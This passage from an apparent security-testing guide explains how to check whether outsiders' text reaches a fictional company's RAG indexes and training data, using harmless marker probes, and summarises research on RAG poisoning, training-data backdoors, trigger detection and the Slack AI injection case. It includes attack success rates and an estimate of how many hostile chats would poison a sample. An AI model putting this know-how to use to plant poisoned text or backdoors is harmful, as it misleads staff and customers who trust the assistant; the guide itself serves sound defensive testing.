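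A model may show no sign of the probes even if the company didn't exclude them. The copies may have been too few, too early or too late, the input may have shown the code, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that other queries might recover a code that their tests did not. Mitchell and colleagues consider a clean result necessary but often insufficient for treating a model as private. If Brindlecote's separate copy gave no sign of the colour codes, the report should still state that three of them were in the frozen sample.

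### Behavioural canaries for reinforcement learning

Codes are even less useful when a company uses ratings for reinforcement learning. In this final training step, a scoring model rewards the answers that people are likely to prefer. This mostly changes how the model answers and gives it little reason to memorise a string in a document. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested random strings planted in documents. At a 10% false-positive rate, the test detected 10% of the models that had trained on those documents, which is no better than guessing.

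The three Google researchers therefore planted a habit to help outsiders check whether AI providers keep their promises not to train on customers' documents. A provider that keeps such a promise may still train on the question, the answer and the rating, but not on the document.

Each behavioural canary pairs a document containing a rare trigger phrase with a question that asks for a harmless pattern in the answer if the document contains that phrase. The pattern might be a row of emoji or a meaningless string of capital letters. When the trigger is present, the auditor rates answers that include the pattern slightly higher. If the provider trains with the documents, the scoring model can learn to connect the trigger with the pattern, and reinforcement learning passes some of this preference on to the final model. If the provider leaves the documents out, the scoring model has no trigger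 to learn from.

To test a finished model, the auditor measures the probability of the pattern with and without the trigger in the document. The model's score is the difference, averaged over many new documents. Each model therefore gets one score, however many documents the auditor uses.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. Canaries made up 1% of the training examples. At a 10% false-positive rate, the audit detected 67% of the models trained on the documents in the question-answering task and 60% in the meeting-summary task. These figures are uncertain because each group had only 50 models, and the range for the 67% figure is 33% to 77%. Some models showed a clear signal and others almost none, even though they were trained under the same rules.

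Most of the signal disappeared during reinforcement learning. The final models kept about 17% of the scoring model's preference in one task and 23% in the other. The signal also weakened when canaries made up 0.5% of the data and nearly vanished at 0.1%. Brindlecote's tester could not use this method within the agreed limits, because only about four of the 40 permitted chats would be included, making up 0.1% of a training sample of 4,000.

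The audit also needs token probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google offered them through some services, but availability varies and could end. Without token probabilities, an auditor would have to generate many answers and count the patterns, which takes more queries and gives a weaker test. The experiments used small models, with about two billion parameters or fewer. They did not simulate the filtering a real provider might apply, and they relied on the assumption that the planted examples reached the training data.

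### The base rate

A 10% false-positive rate does not mean that 90% of accusations are correct. That share, called precision, also depends on how many providers break their promises. If π is the share that do, then

precision = 0.67π ÷ (0.67π + 0.10(1 − π)).

A hypothetical audit covers 2,000 providers. If half of them train on documents they promised to leave out, the audit flags 670 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 100 of the other 1,000. Of these 770 flags, 87% are correct. If only one provider in twenty breaks its promise, the audit flags 67 of those 100 and wrongly flags 190 of the other 1,900, so only 67 of the 257 flags, or about 26%, are correct.

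| Share of providers that break the promise | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 6% |

Nobody knows the true share, so a single flag should lead to further investigation, not a public accusation. Searching the data for the marker gives a result that hardly depends on the base rate, because a random twelve-character marker is very unlikely to appear by chance.

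A stricter threshold could improve precision. Chen and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed about the same at lower false-positive rates. If the audit flagged only 2% of honest providers and still caught 67% of dishonest ones, precision in the one-in-twenty case would rise to about 64%. But 2% is just one model out of the 50 trained without documents, and 50 models are too few to measure such a low rate reliably.

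Asking the same model more questions would not solve the problem either, since much of the variation comes from the training run. A better check would be to plant new canaries and test the provider's next model. If the two results were independent and the provider had not changed its practice, a second flag would raise the probability in the one-in-twenty case from 26% to about 70%.

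## What counts as evidence of unvalidated ingestion

Brindlecote's tester has found markers from five of the six index routes in the second index, and three more in the frozen training sample. To report a route as unvalidated ingestion, the tester has to show that

- the text entered by the route under test
- it reached people other than the submitter, or a training run
- no effective check stood in the way.

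A unique marker, its register entry and the source field on the stored chunk together show which route a text took, and a search from a second account shows that another user can retrieve it. It is harder to prove that no check took place, because a harmless text can also pass a good check. For example, a reviewer could read the bread bin post and correctly approve it.

A check is effective only if rejecting text keeps it out. Brindlecote's support agents read all five tickets, and one of them replied that the company doesn't sell the product. That ticket went into the index with the others because the nightly read doesn't take agents' replies into account.

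How many chats the annotators read matters as much as how well they judge them. They read 200 of the 4,000 chats in the training sample, or 5%. Even if they would have rejected every probe they saw, they had an 86% chance (0.95³) of seeing none of the three probes.

Content can also change after it has been checked. Trail of Bits describes split-view poisoning, in which an attacker alters a web page after a developer has chosen it as a source. If a reviewer approves a probe, the tester should edit it and see whether the new text is reviewed too.

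### What each stage proves

| Stage | Supporting record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Upload receipt, ticket number or logged chat | The entrance took the text | Whether the text went any further |
| Stored | Chunk with its ID, text, source and indexing time, or a match in the frozen training file | The text got through every step before the store | Who can retrieve it, and whether anyone approved it |
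| Used | Search log from a second account, or a training record with the file's checksum | The text reached another person's search or a training run | Whether it affected an answer |
| Effective | Saved answer with the question, account, time, model version and settings | The assistant got the marker from somewhere | Where it came from, unless the prompt log shows the chunk |

An upload receipt proves only acceptance. Brindlecote's parts feed issued one for every probe that it later rejected.

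An answer that contains the marker will probably impress managers most, but on its own it is poor evidence of how the marker reached the model. The tester should save the answer with the prompt log and the stored chunk. For tests of AI agents, OWASP AI Exchange also advises reporting how often a result recurred instead of a single pass or fail. For example, "The assistant repeated the codes from three of five tickets" is more useful than "the attack worked".

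The three probes in the rated chats got no further than the second stage because the data team removed them before training. The tester can still say that the probes would have reached the training run, provided the data team confirms that no other check comes between the freeze and training. A claim about a finished model needs separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues accept random markers, statistical watermarks and the extraction of long passages from the model as such evidence, because each can keep the risk of a false accusation low.

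### Whether entry alone is a flaw

Security specialists disagree about whether a tester needs to show that a check is missing. OWASP advises developers to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. By that standard, any outsider's text in a shared index is a flaw. AppSec Labs similarly treats a planted document that the system retrieves for another user as a sign of a context-poisoning weakness. The argument for this strict view is that anyone who can write to the index can attack it, and a filter can't reliably identify attackers.

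Trail of Bits also doubt the filters but draw a different conclusion. They argue that no algorithm can flawlessly tell whether a forum post is misleading, so any sufficiently useful RAG system will index some bad content. They call the ability to include untrusted documents "a desired feature" because people want to search websites, comments and files from users. Their findings on Ask Astro therefore concern missing deletions and forged authors, not the decision to read public forums.

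In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported that someone could plant instructions in messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and influence what its AI assistant told another user. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack found insufficient evidence of a vulnerability five days later. Slack explained that every member of a workspace can search its public channels and called this "intended behavior." The software developer Willison (2024) objected that Slack had missed how serious the problem was, because planted text could make the assistant produce links that leak private information. Slack later patched an issue, according to SC Media.

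Slack's reply addressed reach, since members are supposed to be able to search public channels. It did not address content, which here means whether any member's message should be able to steer the answer another member gets. An operator who calls a route intended should therefore have to state separately that its source, content and reach are each intended.

With that condition, Trail of Bits' view is the better basis for a test. Under the strict view, every assistant built to search a forum would fail, and its operator would learn nothing new. But the operator has to write down what it intends before the test starts, or it could excuse any result afterwards.

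According to Brindlecote's statement for the forum, any registered member may write posts, customers may see them in answers, and moderators remove false ones. Brindlecote therefore chose deliberately who can write posts and who can see them, and it relies on moderators to check the content. Of the five probes, the moderators removed only the one that a member had reported, and nobody looked at the other four before the crawl. Content on this route is therefore checked only if somebody reports the post before the crawl.

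People also read a post differently when it appears in an answer. On the forum, they can see that a stranger wrote it. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain points out that an AI answer comes from the company, whereas a search result points to somebody else's page. Brindlecote's prompt log shows that the software passes forum text to the model without labelling it as a forum post, so the assistant can't easily warn customers about it.

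Research on medical questions gives little support for the reply Brindlecote might make, that the model will recognise false statements itself. In *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an account of a large study by the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, co-author Eyal Klang warns that AI systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. They may repeat a made-up recommendation from a hospital discharge note as if it were standard care.

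### Reading matched pairs

Matched pairs turn the argument about the operator's intentions into an observation.

| Document that meets the rule | Document that breaks it | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Enters | Enters | The rule did not work |
| Enters | Stays out | The rule probably worked, if the log gives it as the reason |
| Stays out | Stays out | The pair says nothing about the rule, and the route or the test may be broken |
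| Stays out | Enters | The rule did not work, and something else stopped the permitted document |

The tester submits two pairs of tickets to test Brindlecote's rule that only closed tickets enter the index. The next morning, all four are in the index, including the open ones. One open ticket would have been enough to refute the rule, because the rule allows no exceptions.

The permitted document matters most when the prohibited one stays out. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers of AI agents to confirm first that a control works under normal conditions, since otherwise they can't tell an untested control from one that fails under attack. If a closed ticket, which is permitted, were also missing, the open ticket's absence might only mean that the nightly read had crashed.

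The tester uses two pairs of manuals to check the shared drive's rule on who may add them. In each pair, a coin toss decides which manual is saved from the agency's account and which from an ordinary employee's. Both manuals saved from the agency's account enter the index, and the drive refuses both from the employee's account. If only the wording mattered, this result would have a probability of ½ × ½, or one in four. With five pairs, the probability of the same pattern would fall to one in 32, or about 3%. Brindlecote doesn't need more pairs, because the drive's log records both refusals as "no write permission".

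### Markers that appear for another reason

A marker can turn up in an answer even though the route under test is closed.

Brindlecote's forum is public, so an assistant with live web search could find the bread bin post when someone asks about it. The simplest control is to turn web search off. An outside tester who can't do that can use the crawl schedule. If the assistant gives the code on Friday and the forum crawl runs on Sunday, the code didn't come from the crawl. The forum's server log may also show a visit at the time of the question, although a search engine could supply the text from its own copy without visiting.

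Some assistants store details from a user's earlier chats, so a tester who typed the colour code last week may get it back from memory. The marker must therefore never have appeared in the second account, and that account's memory should be off. AppSec Labs also test simultaneous sessions, sessions resumed after a gap and the same user on two devices, and check whether conversation history survives signing out. Ruling out memory is especially important for the rated chats, where the tester had to type every code into the assistant.

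**The submitter's private store.** The control is again the second account, which should belong to a different customer or team, because two colleagues may share a folder without realising it.

Models often accept what a question tells them, including any marker it contains. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or an illness. Six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50–82% of their answers. A warning in the prompt reduced the average from 66% to 44%, but setting the models to give their most predictable answers made no significant difference. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that the chatbots confidently explained conditions that don't exist. The models are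 old, and GPT-4o was the best of them. Newer ones may do better, but a tester shouldn't rely on that.

The tester therefore learns nothing from asking "Is H4WW9C2T4GZB the colour code of the Dravelmoor bread bin?" and should instead ask what the colour code is. An assistant may invent a code for a product it has never heard of, but it won't invent that exact code.

Each round of testing needs new markers, because a marker from an earlier test may still be in an old index, a cache or a colleague's notes. The baseline questions should reveal any new markers that have already leaked.

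### Invented facts on the open web

In two well-known experiments, people planted invented facts online. Both show how hard it is to tell from a model's answer how the planted text reached the model.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screen light. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team spread the name in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted before review). In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT all presented the condition as real. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, so the models could have elaborated on the name. The answers to questions that described only the symptoms are much better evidence of ingestion,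 because a model is very unlikely to invent the same name by chance.

The planted text had clearly reached the systems, but the answers alone don't show whether this happened through training or live search. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström traces the result to Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages that developers use for training. She also mentions that AI systems now take in information from the internet in real time. Live search is the likelier explanation for the earliest answers, because the first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April, which left a few weeks at most to collect the text, train a model and release it. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

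For later answers, either explanation is possible. A peer-reviewed journal article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave the systems another source. Osmanovic Thunström could have told the sources apart by using a different invented name in each. Asking the same questions with web search off would have helped distinguish training from search. The name now has its own Wikipedia page, so it is useless as a marker. An illness would also be a poor subject for a probe document because someone might act on it, although the team consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm.

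The experiment would have produced a false negative if Osmanovic Thunström had stopped at the chatbot's first answer. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

Germain's experiment is easier to interpret. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. They almost certainly got it through live search, because a day is too short for a normal cycle of training and release. Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who use hula hoops. While interviewing him, Scientific American's presenter typed the topic into Google and it returned his fictional officers,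 which confirms that the text reached people other than its author.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published an article that named her the winner of a later contest, but the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his claim had more coverage, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, her page may have been available to the system but ranked below his. A probe about a subject that nobody else has written about avoids this competition.

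Germain showed the entry and reach that the standard for unvalidated ingestion requires, but he couldn't see what checks Google and OpenAI applied. Both companies told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. A web search tool is meant to read strangers' pages, so the remaining question is whether its ranking and other safeguards do enough to keep false pages out of answers.

### Probes that get in unnoticed

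The opposite error is to call a route closed when it is open.

| Cause | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The tester looks before the crawl or export has finished | Wait until a newer ordinary document has arrived |
| Ranking | Other chunks match the question better | Search the stored text for the exact marker |
| Sampling | The random draw leaves the chat out | Search the exports from before the draw |
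| Lost marker | A parser, filter or chunk boundary damages the code | Search for the product name too, and run a harmless file through the parser |
| Silent model | The model receives the chunk but leaves out the code | Read the prompt log |

A low rank does not protect against unvalidated content. The Brindlecote ticket that ranked fourteenth could reach the top ten for a slightly different question. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing documents that are unlikely to rank first, because hybrid search and software that re-sorts results can return unexpected chunks.

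One more control checks for several of these causes at once. The tester submits a document through a path that everyone agrees is open, such as a page added by the wiki's own administrator, and looks for it the same way as the probes. If it doesn't turn up either, the tester can't conclude anything from the probes' absence.

### What a negative result rules out

Suppose a tester submits 30 probes by one route and none gets in. If the route really admits a share p of such documents, and each one has an independent chance, the probability that all n stay out is

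(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest rate compatible with the result is usually taken as the one at which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Probes submitted, none admitted | Highest compatible admission rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If none of 30 test documents gets in, the true rate could still be near 10%, and even with none of 300 it could be near 1%. A 1% rate may still be too high because attackers can try repeatedly. At that rate, someone who submits 100 documents has a 63% chance of getting at least one in. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a result with serious consequences just because testers seldom saw it.

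The limits apply only to submissions like those in the test. Thirty short posts about invented kitchenware provide little evidence about how the system handles long PDFs, and none about how it handles hostile text written to get past a filter. The limits are also valid only if the probes are independent. If a moderator blocks the tester's only account after the first post, the other 29 rejections add no information.

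The calculation also assumes that the tester would notice every admitted probe, but an outsider who sees only answers would miss some. At Brindlecote, the assistant repeated the codes of 18 of the 24 probes in the index, or 75%. If that share held elsewhere, finding no matches in the answers to 30 questions would be compatible with an admission rate as high as 9.5% ÷ 0.75, or nearly 13%. Random sampling raises the limit much more. If 30 rated chats leave no trace in a sample of one chat in ten, the limit is 9.5% ÷ 0.10, or 95%, so the result rules out almost nothing.

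A recorded reason can be stronger evidence than a count. The parts feed rejected all five probes, but that count alone is compatible with an admission rate of 45%. The import log shows that each probe was rejected for an unknown part number, and the program applies that rule to every entry, so the tester can conclude that the feed keeps out unknown products.

### Verdicts for Brindlecote

Here "confirmed" means that the records show entry by the route, reach beyond the submitter and no effective check.

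| Route | Observation | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Upload page | Second account retrieves five of five probes; logs show only a virus scan and a format check | Unvalidated ingestion confirmed; one customer's text can reach the others |
| Support tickets | Staff account retrieves four of five; open tickets enter like closed ones; customer account retrieves none | Unvalidated ingestion confirmed for the staff assistant; the limit on reach held for these tickets |
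| Staff wiki | Second account retrieves five of five; settings require no approval | Nobody checks content; this is a flaw unless Brindlecote has decided to trust all 320 authors |
| Shared drive | Agency's manuals enter; drive refuses both from an unapproved employee | The source rule worked; the test found no check on what approved authors write |
| Product forum | Four of five enter and three are retrieved; moderators remove one after a report | Unvalidated ingestion confirmed; moderation covers only reported posts |
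| Parts feed | None of five enters; log gives unknown part numbers | A check keeps out unknown products; false statements about genuine parts remain untested |
| Rated chats | Three of 40 reach the frozen sample unread; data team removes them | Outsiders' text can reach training without review; no conclusion about any trained model |
| Withheld markers | None of 70 appears in the index, answers or training data | No sign of false matches |

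## How serious a confirmed route is, and how to report it

Three of Brindlecote's routes meet the standard for unvalidated ingestion: the upload page, the support tickets and the forum. How serious that is depends on what an attacker could do with the same access. Harmless probes can't show this, but published experiments with real attacks give some idea of the possible damage and the conditions it requires.

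### Hostile text in a retrieval index

An attacker who can add text to an index may want the assistant to give a particular false answer, refuse certain questions, or refuse every question that mentions a certain topic. At Brindlecote, support staff might get the wrong refund limit, or customers might get no answer about a recalled toaster.

A few planted texts can be enough to make a system give a false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) took 100 factual questions from each of three public question sets, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and to 99% and 91% of those from the other two sets. Across eight models, the figure was between 88% and 99%.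 The simulated attacker could not see the collection, examine the search software or query the model.

But the set-up helped the attacker in other ways. The attacker knew which questions people would ask, and each had a short, definite answer. The system gave the model only five texts, so the planted ones could fill every place. The attack worked less often when the system retrieved more texts. Zou and colleagues also assumed the attacker could get the planted texts into the collection.

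Retrieving more texts per question does not reliably protect against the attack. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50 retrieved texts per question, and it still worked for 64–87% of questions, depending on the question set. The share of correct answers fell from 74–82% to 13–33%.

Other correct documents in the collection can affect an attack's success much more. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. Their standard set-up used GPT-4o mini and five retrieved texts. They ran every attack on the original collections, then again after adding more texts that contained the correct answers. The table gives the success rates of four attacks on Natural Questions.

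| Attack | Original collection | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the search software | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, which aims at a false answer with few texts | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamOracle, which makes the system refuse chosen questions | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| AgentPoison, which makes it refuse questions with a trigger | 99% | 5% | 3% |

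In the original collection, a search usually found only one text with the correct answer, so planted texts faced little competition. The additions gave the model several correct texts to rely on. The attack that held up best was CorruptRAG-AK, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). It plants only one text per question, so limiting the number of submissions is weak protection.

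Brindlecote probably has dozens of documents about descaling its best-selling kettle and almost none about a rare fault in a new mixer. An attacker would therefore do best to target questions that the company's own documents barely answer, which are also the questions where staff most need the assistant.

Planted texts that worked on a simple RAG system also worked on several more elaborate designs, including systems that search images and agents that look up past solutions. They worked less well in long conversations, where the system rewrites each question before searching, and in a design that searches only when necessary. The best of the seven defences cut the success rate of every attack on Natural Questions to 6% or less, but Zhang, Xin and colleagues still judge its overall protection partial.

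### Hostile examples in training data

An attacker who can add documents to the training data can try to build a backdoor into the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) studies how many documents this takes. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more training text for the larger ones. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

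Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text of a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% of that of the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

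Brindlecote doesn't train models from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to its situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model still refused. For a given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor worked about equally well with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. These results don't make 250 a threshold for fine-tuning, because that figure comes from a different kind of training and a different backdoor.

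Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests. They did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the safety training that developers normally add, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also note that few people have studied whether an attacker could realistically get examples into fine-tuning data, which a probe test can check for one company.

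At Brindlecote, the random draw makes such an attack laborious but not impossible. Suppose an attacker wants 200 examples in the quarterly sample, the number that Hillel and colleagues used to teach a model invented facts. If y hostile chats join the 40,000 ordinary ones that pass the filters, the expected number in the sample of 4,000 is

4,000 × y ÷ (40,000 + y) = 200, so y ≈ 2,105.

The filters removed 5% of the tester's chats. At that rate, the attacker would need to submit about 2,200 rated chats in a quarter, or 24 a day. A script could easily do this if nothing limits the number of chats per person. Whether 200 examples would change Brindlecote's model is unknown.

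### Why a small share is no reassurance

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that ordinary examples can make a fixed set of poisoned ones more powerful. Managers may therefore be wrong to expect 200 hostile examples to have little effect among thousands of ordinary ones.

In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned somebody else.

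Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether German goes with the task or with the name Michael, because the two always appear together. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the German influence, which makes the name the more likely cause. Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers.

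The effect also occurred with ordinary text. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which "Michael" asked for the name of a bird and was given one that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. When a question mentioned Michael, the model answered in a 19th-century style 8% of the time. This rose to 72% after they added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with modern names.

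This result has limits that matter for a severity rating. The language models had only four or eight billion parameters, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one comparison on the bird task, 600 produced the old style 77% of the time, but 100 did so only 8% of the time. The 5,000 number lists outnumber Brindlecote's whole quarterly sample.

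Even so, the finding means that a low percentage of outside content doesn't make a training set safe, so the tester should report both how many examples one person can submit and what share of the set they make up. It also means that a suspicious batch may create a backdoor once it joins the ordinary data, even if a data team fine-tunes a model on that batch alone and sees nothing unusual.

### Finding a backdoor after training

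If hostile examples get through, the company may have to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to measure how hard this is. The defender in the study can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

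Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients found other odd strings that made the model misbehave, but never the planted trigger. A simple method worked better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by how often they set off the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and among the top three in 17.

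The look-up had a large advantage because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of candidates. Each run took about 3.6 million model answers. If the trigger were an unknown three-token phrase, the same vocabulary would allow 24,000³, or about 14 trillion, candidates. A high rank can also mislead. In one model, 97% of the random tokens set off the behaviour, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the trigger.

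Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger is also difficult. Hughes and colleagues took models with a backdoor that suppressed refusals and deleted half of their attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. The attack's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost around a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made the model's tone negative, the success rate was about 26% after deletions that caused a similar loss of ability, and deleting 90% of the model's parts made the negative tone more common than before.

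Brindlecote would have an advantage over this defender because it has its training files and earlier model versions. It could search those files for suspicious examples and retrain without them. A company that deletes its exports after each training run couldn't do this.

### What a harmless probe leaves unproved

A probe can't show how likely an attack is to succeed. Nobody else has written about the Dravelmoor bread bin, so the tester's post had no competition. A false statement about refunds would compete with the official policy, so it might rarely reach the top ten results or change the model's answer.

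The probes can also make an attack look harder than it is. The tester submitted a few plain texts and did not try to make them rank highly. An attacker could submit many more, watch the results and try again. But a filter for hostile content might block the attacker's text even though it let the bread bin post through. Because the probe results can understate or overstate an attacker's chances, no correction factor can turn them into an attack success rate.

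The wording of the report should keep access and effect apart:

| Wording that goes too far | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Attackers can control the staff assistant. | Anyone with an email address can put text into the staff assistant's index. The assistant repeated text from three of five test tickets. |
| False tickets would succeed 97% of the time. | In published experiments, one attack succeeded for between 3% and 99% of the targeted questions, depending on the set-up. Nobody has measured this at Brindlecote. |
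| Outsiders can backdoor the customer assistant. | Three of 40 test chats reached the frozen training sample unread. The test did not examine whether hostile examples would change a model. |

The rules of the test forbade hostile text, so the test did not measure how dangerous the route is. Operators sometimes wrongly call a finding minor because nobody demonstrated harm. If managers need to know whether an attack would work, they can commission a separate test on an isolated copy of the system, with its own permission and safeguards.

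### Factors that determine severity

Severity depends on the route and on what the system can do with the text:

| Factor | Lower severity | Higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write | A few named employees | Anyone, without an account |
| Who is reached | One small team | Every customer |
| Persistence | The text leaves the index when its source disappears | The text stays after someone deletes the source |
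| Ease of removal | One deletion and a search to confirm it | A return to an older model, or a new training run |
| Ability to act | The assistant writes an answer that a person reads | The assistant sends money, changes accounts or runs code |

Persistence, or how long a text stays if nobody notices it, is separate from ease of removal, or how little work it takes to delete the text once somebody does. Brindlecote's data team can remove a ticket's chunks in minutes, but only if someone knows which ticket to look for.

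The ability to act can matter more than the other factors, because it removes the person who might notice a mistake. A false refund rule in an answer does damage only if an employee believes it, but an assistant that issues refunds itself could apply the rule to hundreds of orders before anyone checked. In the new edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, which drew on thousands of real incidents, excessive agency (giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs) moved from sixth place to third (OWASP, 2026).

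Brindlecote's tester starts with who the text reaches and what the assistant can do, since these limit the possible damage, and then considers the other three factors. Adding up points for all five would be misleading. For example, a route that anyone can write to but that shows each text only to its author would score badly on the first factor and still do little harm to others.

The support tickets reach only staff, and the assistant can only write answers, so the rating starts at medium. The tester raises it to high because anyone with an email address can write a ticket and deleted tickets stay in the index. Trail of Bits likewise gave its only high rating in the Ask Astro audit to missing deletions. The ticket route would return to medium once the connector handles deletions. If Brindlecote let the staff assistant issue refunds, the rating would rise to critical until the company closed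 the route.

The tester also rates the upload page high, because one customer's text can reach the others within minutes and a later date in the file can give it more weight. The rated chats are harder to judge. A model poisoned through them would affect every customer and be the hardest to repair, but an attacker would probably need thousands of chats, and the test did not measure their effect on a model. The tester rates this route medium and recommends training a separate copy of the model to measure that effect.

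### Classification codes

Standard codes let a security team group a finding with similar ones and look up the relevant controls. Neither the codes nor a risk's place on OWASP's list measures how dangerous a particular route is.

| Catalogue | Entry | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Vector and embedding weaknesses, ninth | Routes into a retrieval index |
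| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Data and model poisoning, fifth | Routes into a fine-tuning set |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning | Attacks that a route into an index would allow |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data | Attacks that a route into a fine-tuning set would allow |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | CWE-501, Trust Boundary Violation | Software that mixes trusted and untrusted data |

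The OWASP positions come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project. Both entries have moved down one place since 2025, so a number without a year is ambiguous. In the 2025 edition, "LLM05" was improper output handling and "LLM09" was misinformation. It is safest to cite each entry by its full name and edition.

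OWASP's entries for data poisoning and for vector and embedding weaknesses overlap. The 2025 edition defines data poisoning as manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data, which would also cover a retrieval index. For an index route, the tester can list vector and embedding weaknesses as the main entry and data poisoning as a related one.

When a finding cites a MITRE ATLAS code, it should describe the route as one that "would enable" RAG poisoning, because the tester used a harmless probe and did not observe an attack. CWE-501 describes the weakness itself, and it fits the ticket route because the connector puts strangers' text into the same index as the company's own manuals without checking it.

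For teams that work with other standards, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO.

### A finding for the ticket route

The first few lines of a finding should explain the problem to a manager, and the rest should give an engineer enough detail to repeat the test. The finding should refer to probes by their register numbers and leave out the trigger phrases and markers, because the report, like the register, could end up in the index.

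> Finding 2: Outsiders' support tickets enter the staff assistant's index without an effective check
>
> Severity: High. Anyone with an email address can use this route, and deleted tickets stay in the index. The rating would fall to medium if deletions worked, and rise to critical if the assistant could issue refunds.
>
> Status: Confirmed in the test index, which the live connector feeds. The tester did not try this route on the live index.
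>
> Result: The tester sent five harmless tickets about invented products from an outside email address. All five entered the index after the nightly read. A separate staff account retrieved four of them, and the assistant repeated the codes from three. None of 30 withheld codes appeared anywhere. A customer account could not retrieve the tickets by search or by ID.
>
> Missing check: Support staff read and closed the tickets, but the connector indexes tickets regardless of what staff decide. One ticket entered although an agent had replied that the product did not exist. In a second test, open tickets also entered, contrary to Brindlecote's written rule.
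>
> Removal: The tester deleted the five tickets at their source. After two nightly reads, their text was still in the index and the assistant still repeated three codes. The data team then removed the text by hand.
>
> Possible harm: An outsider could add false information to the index, such as a wrong refund limit. The staff assistant may retrieve it, and staff could then act on it or pass it to customers.
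>
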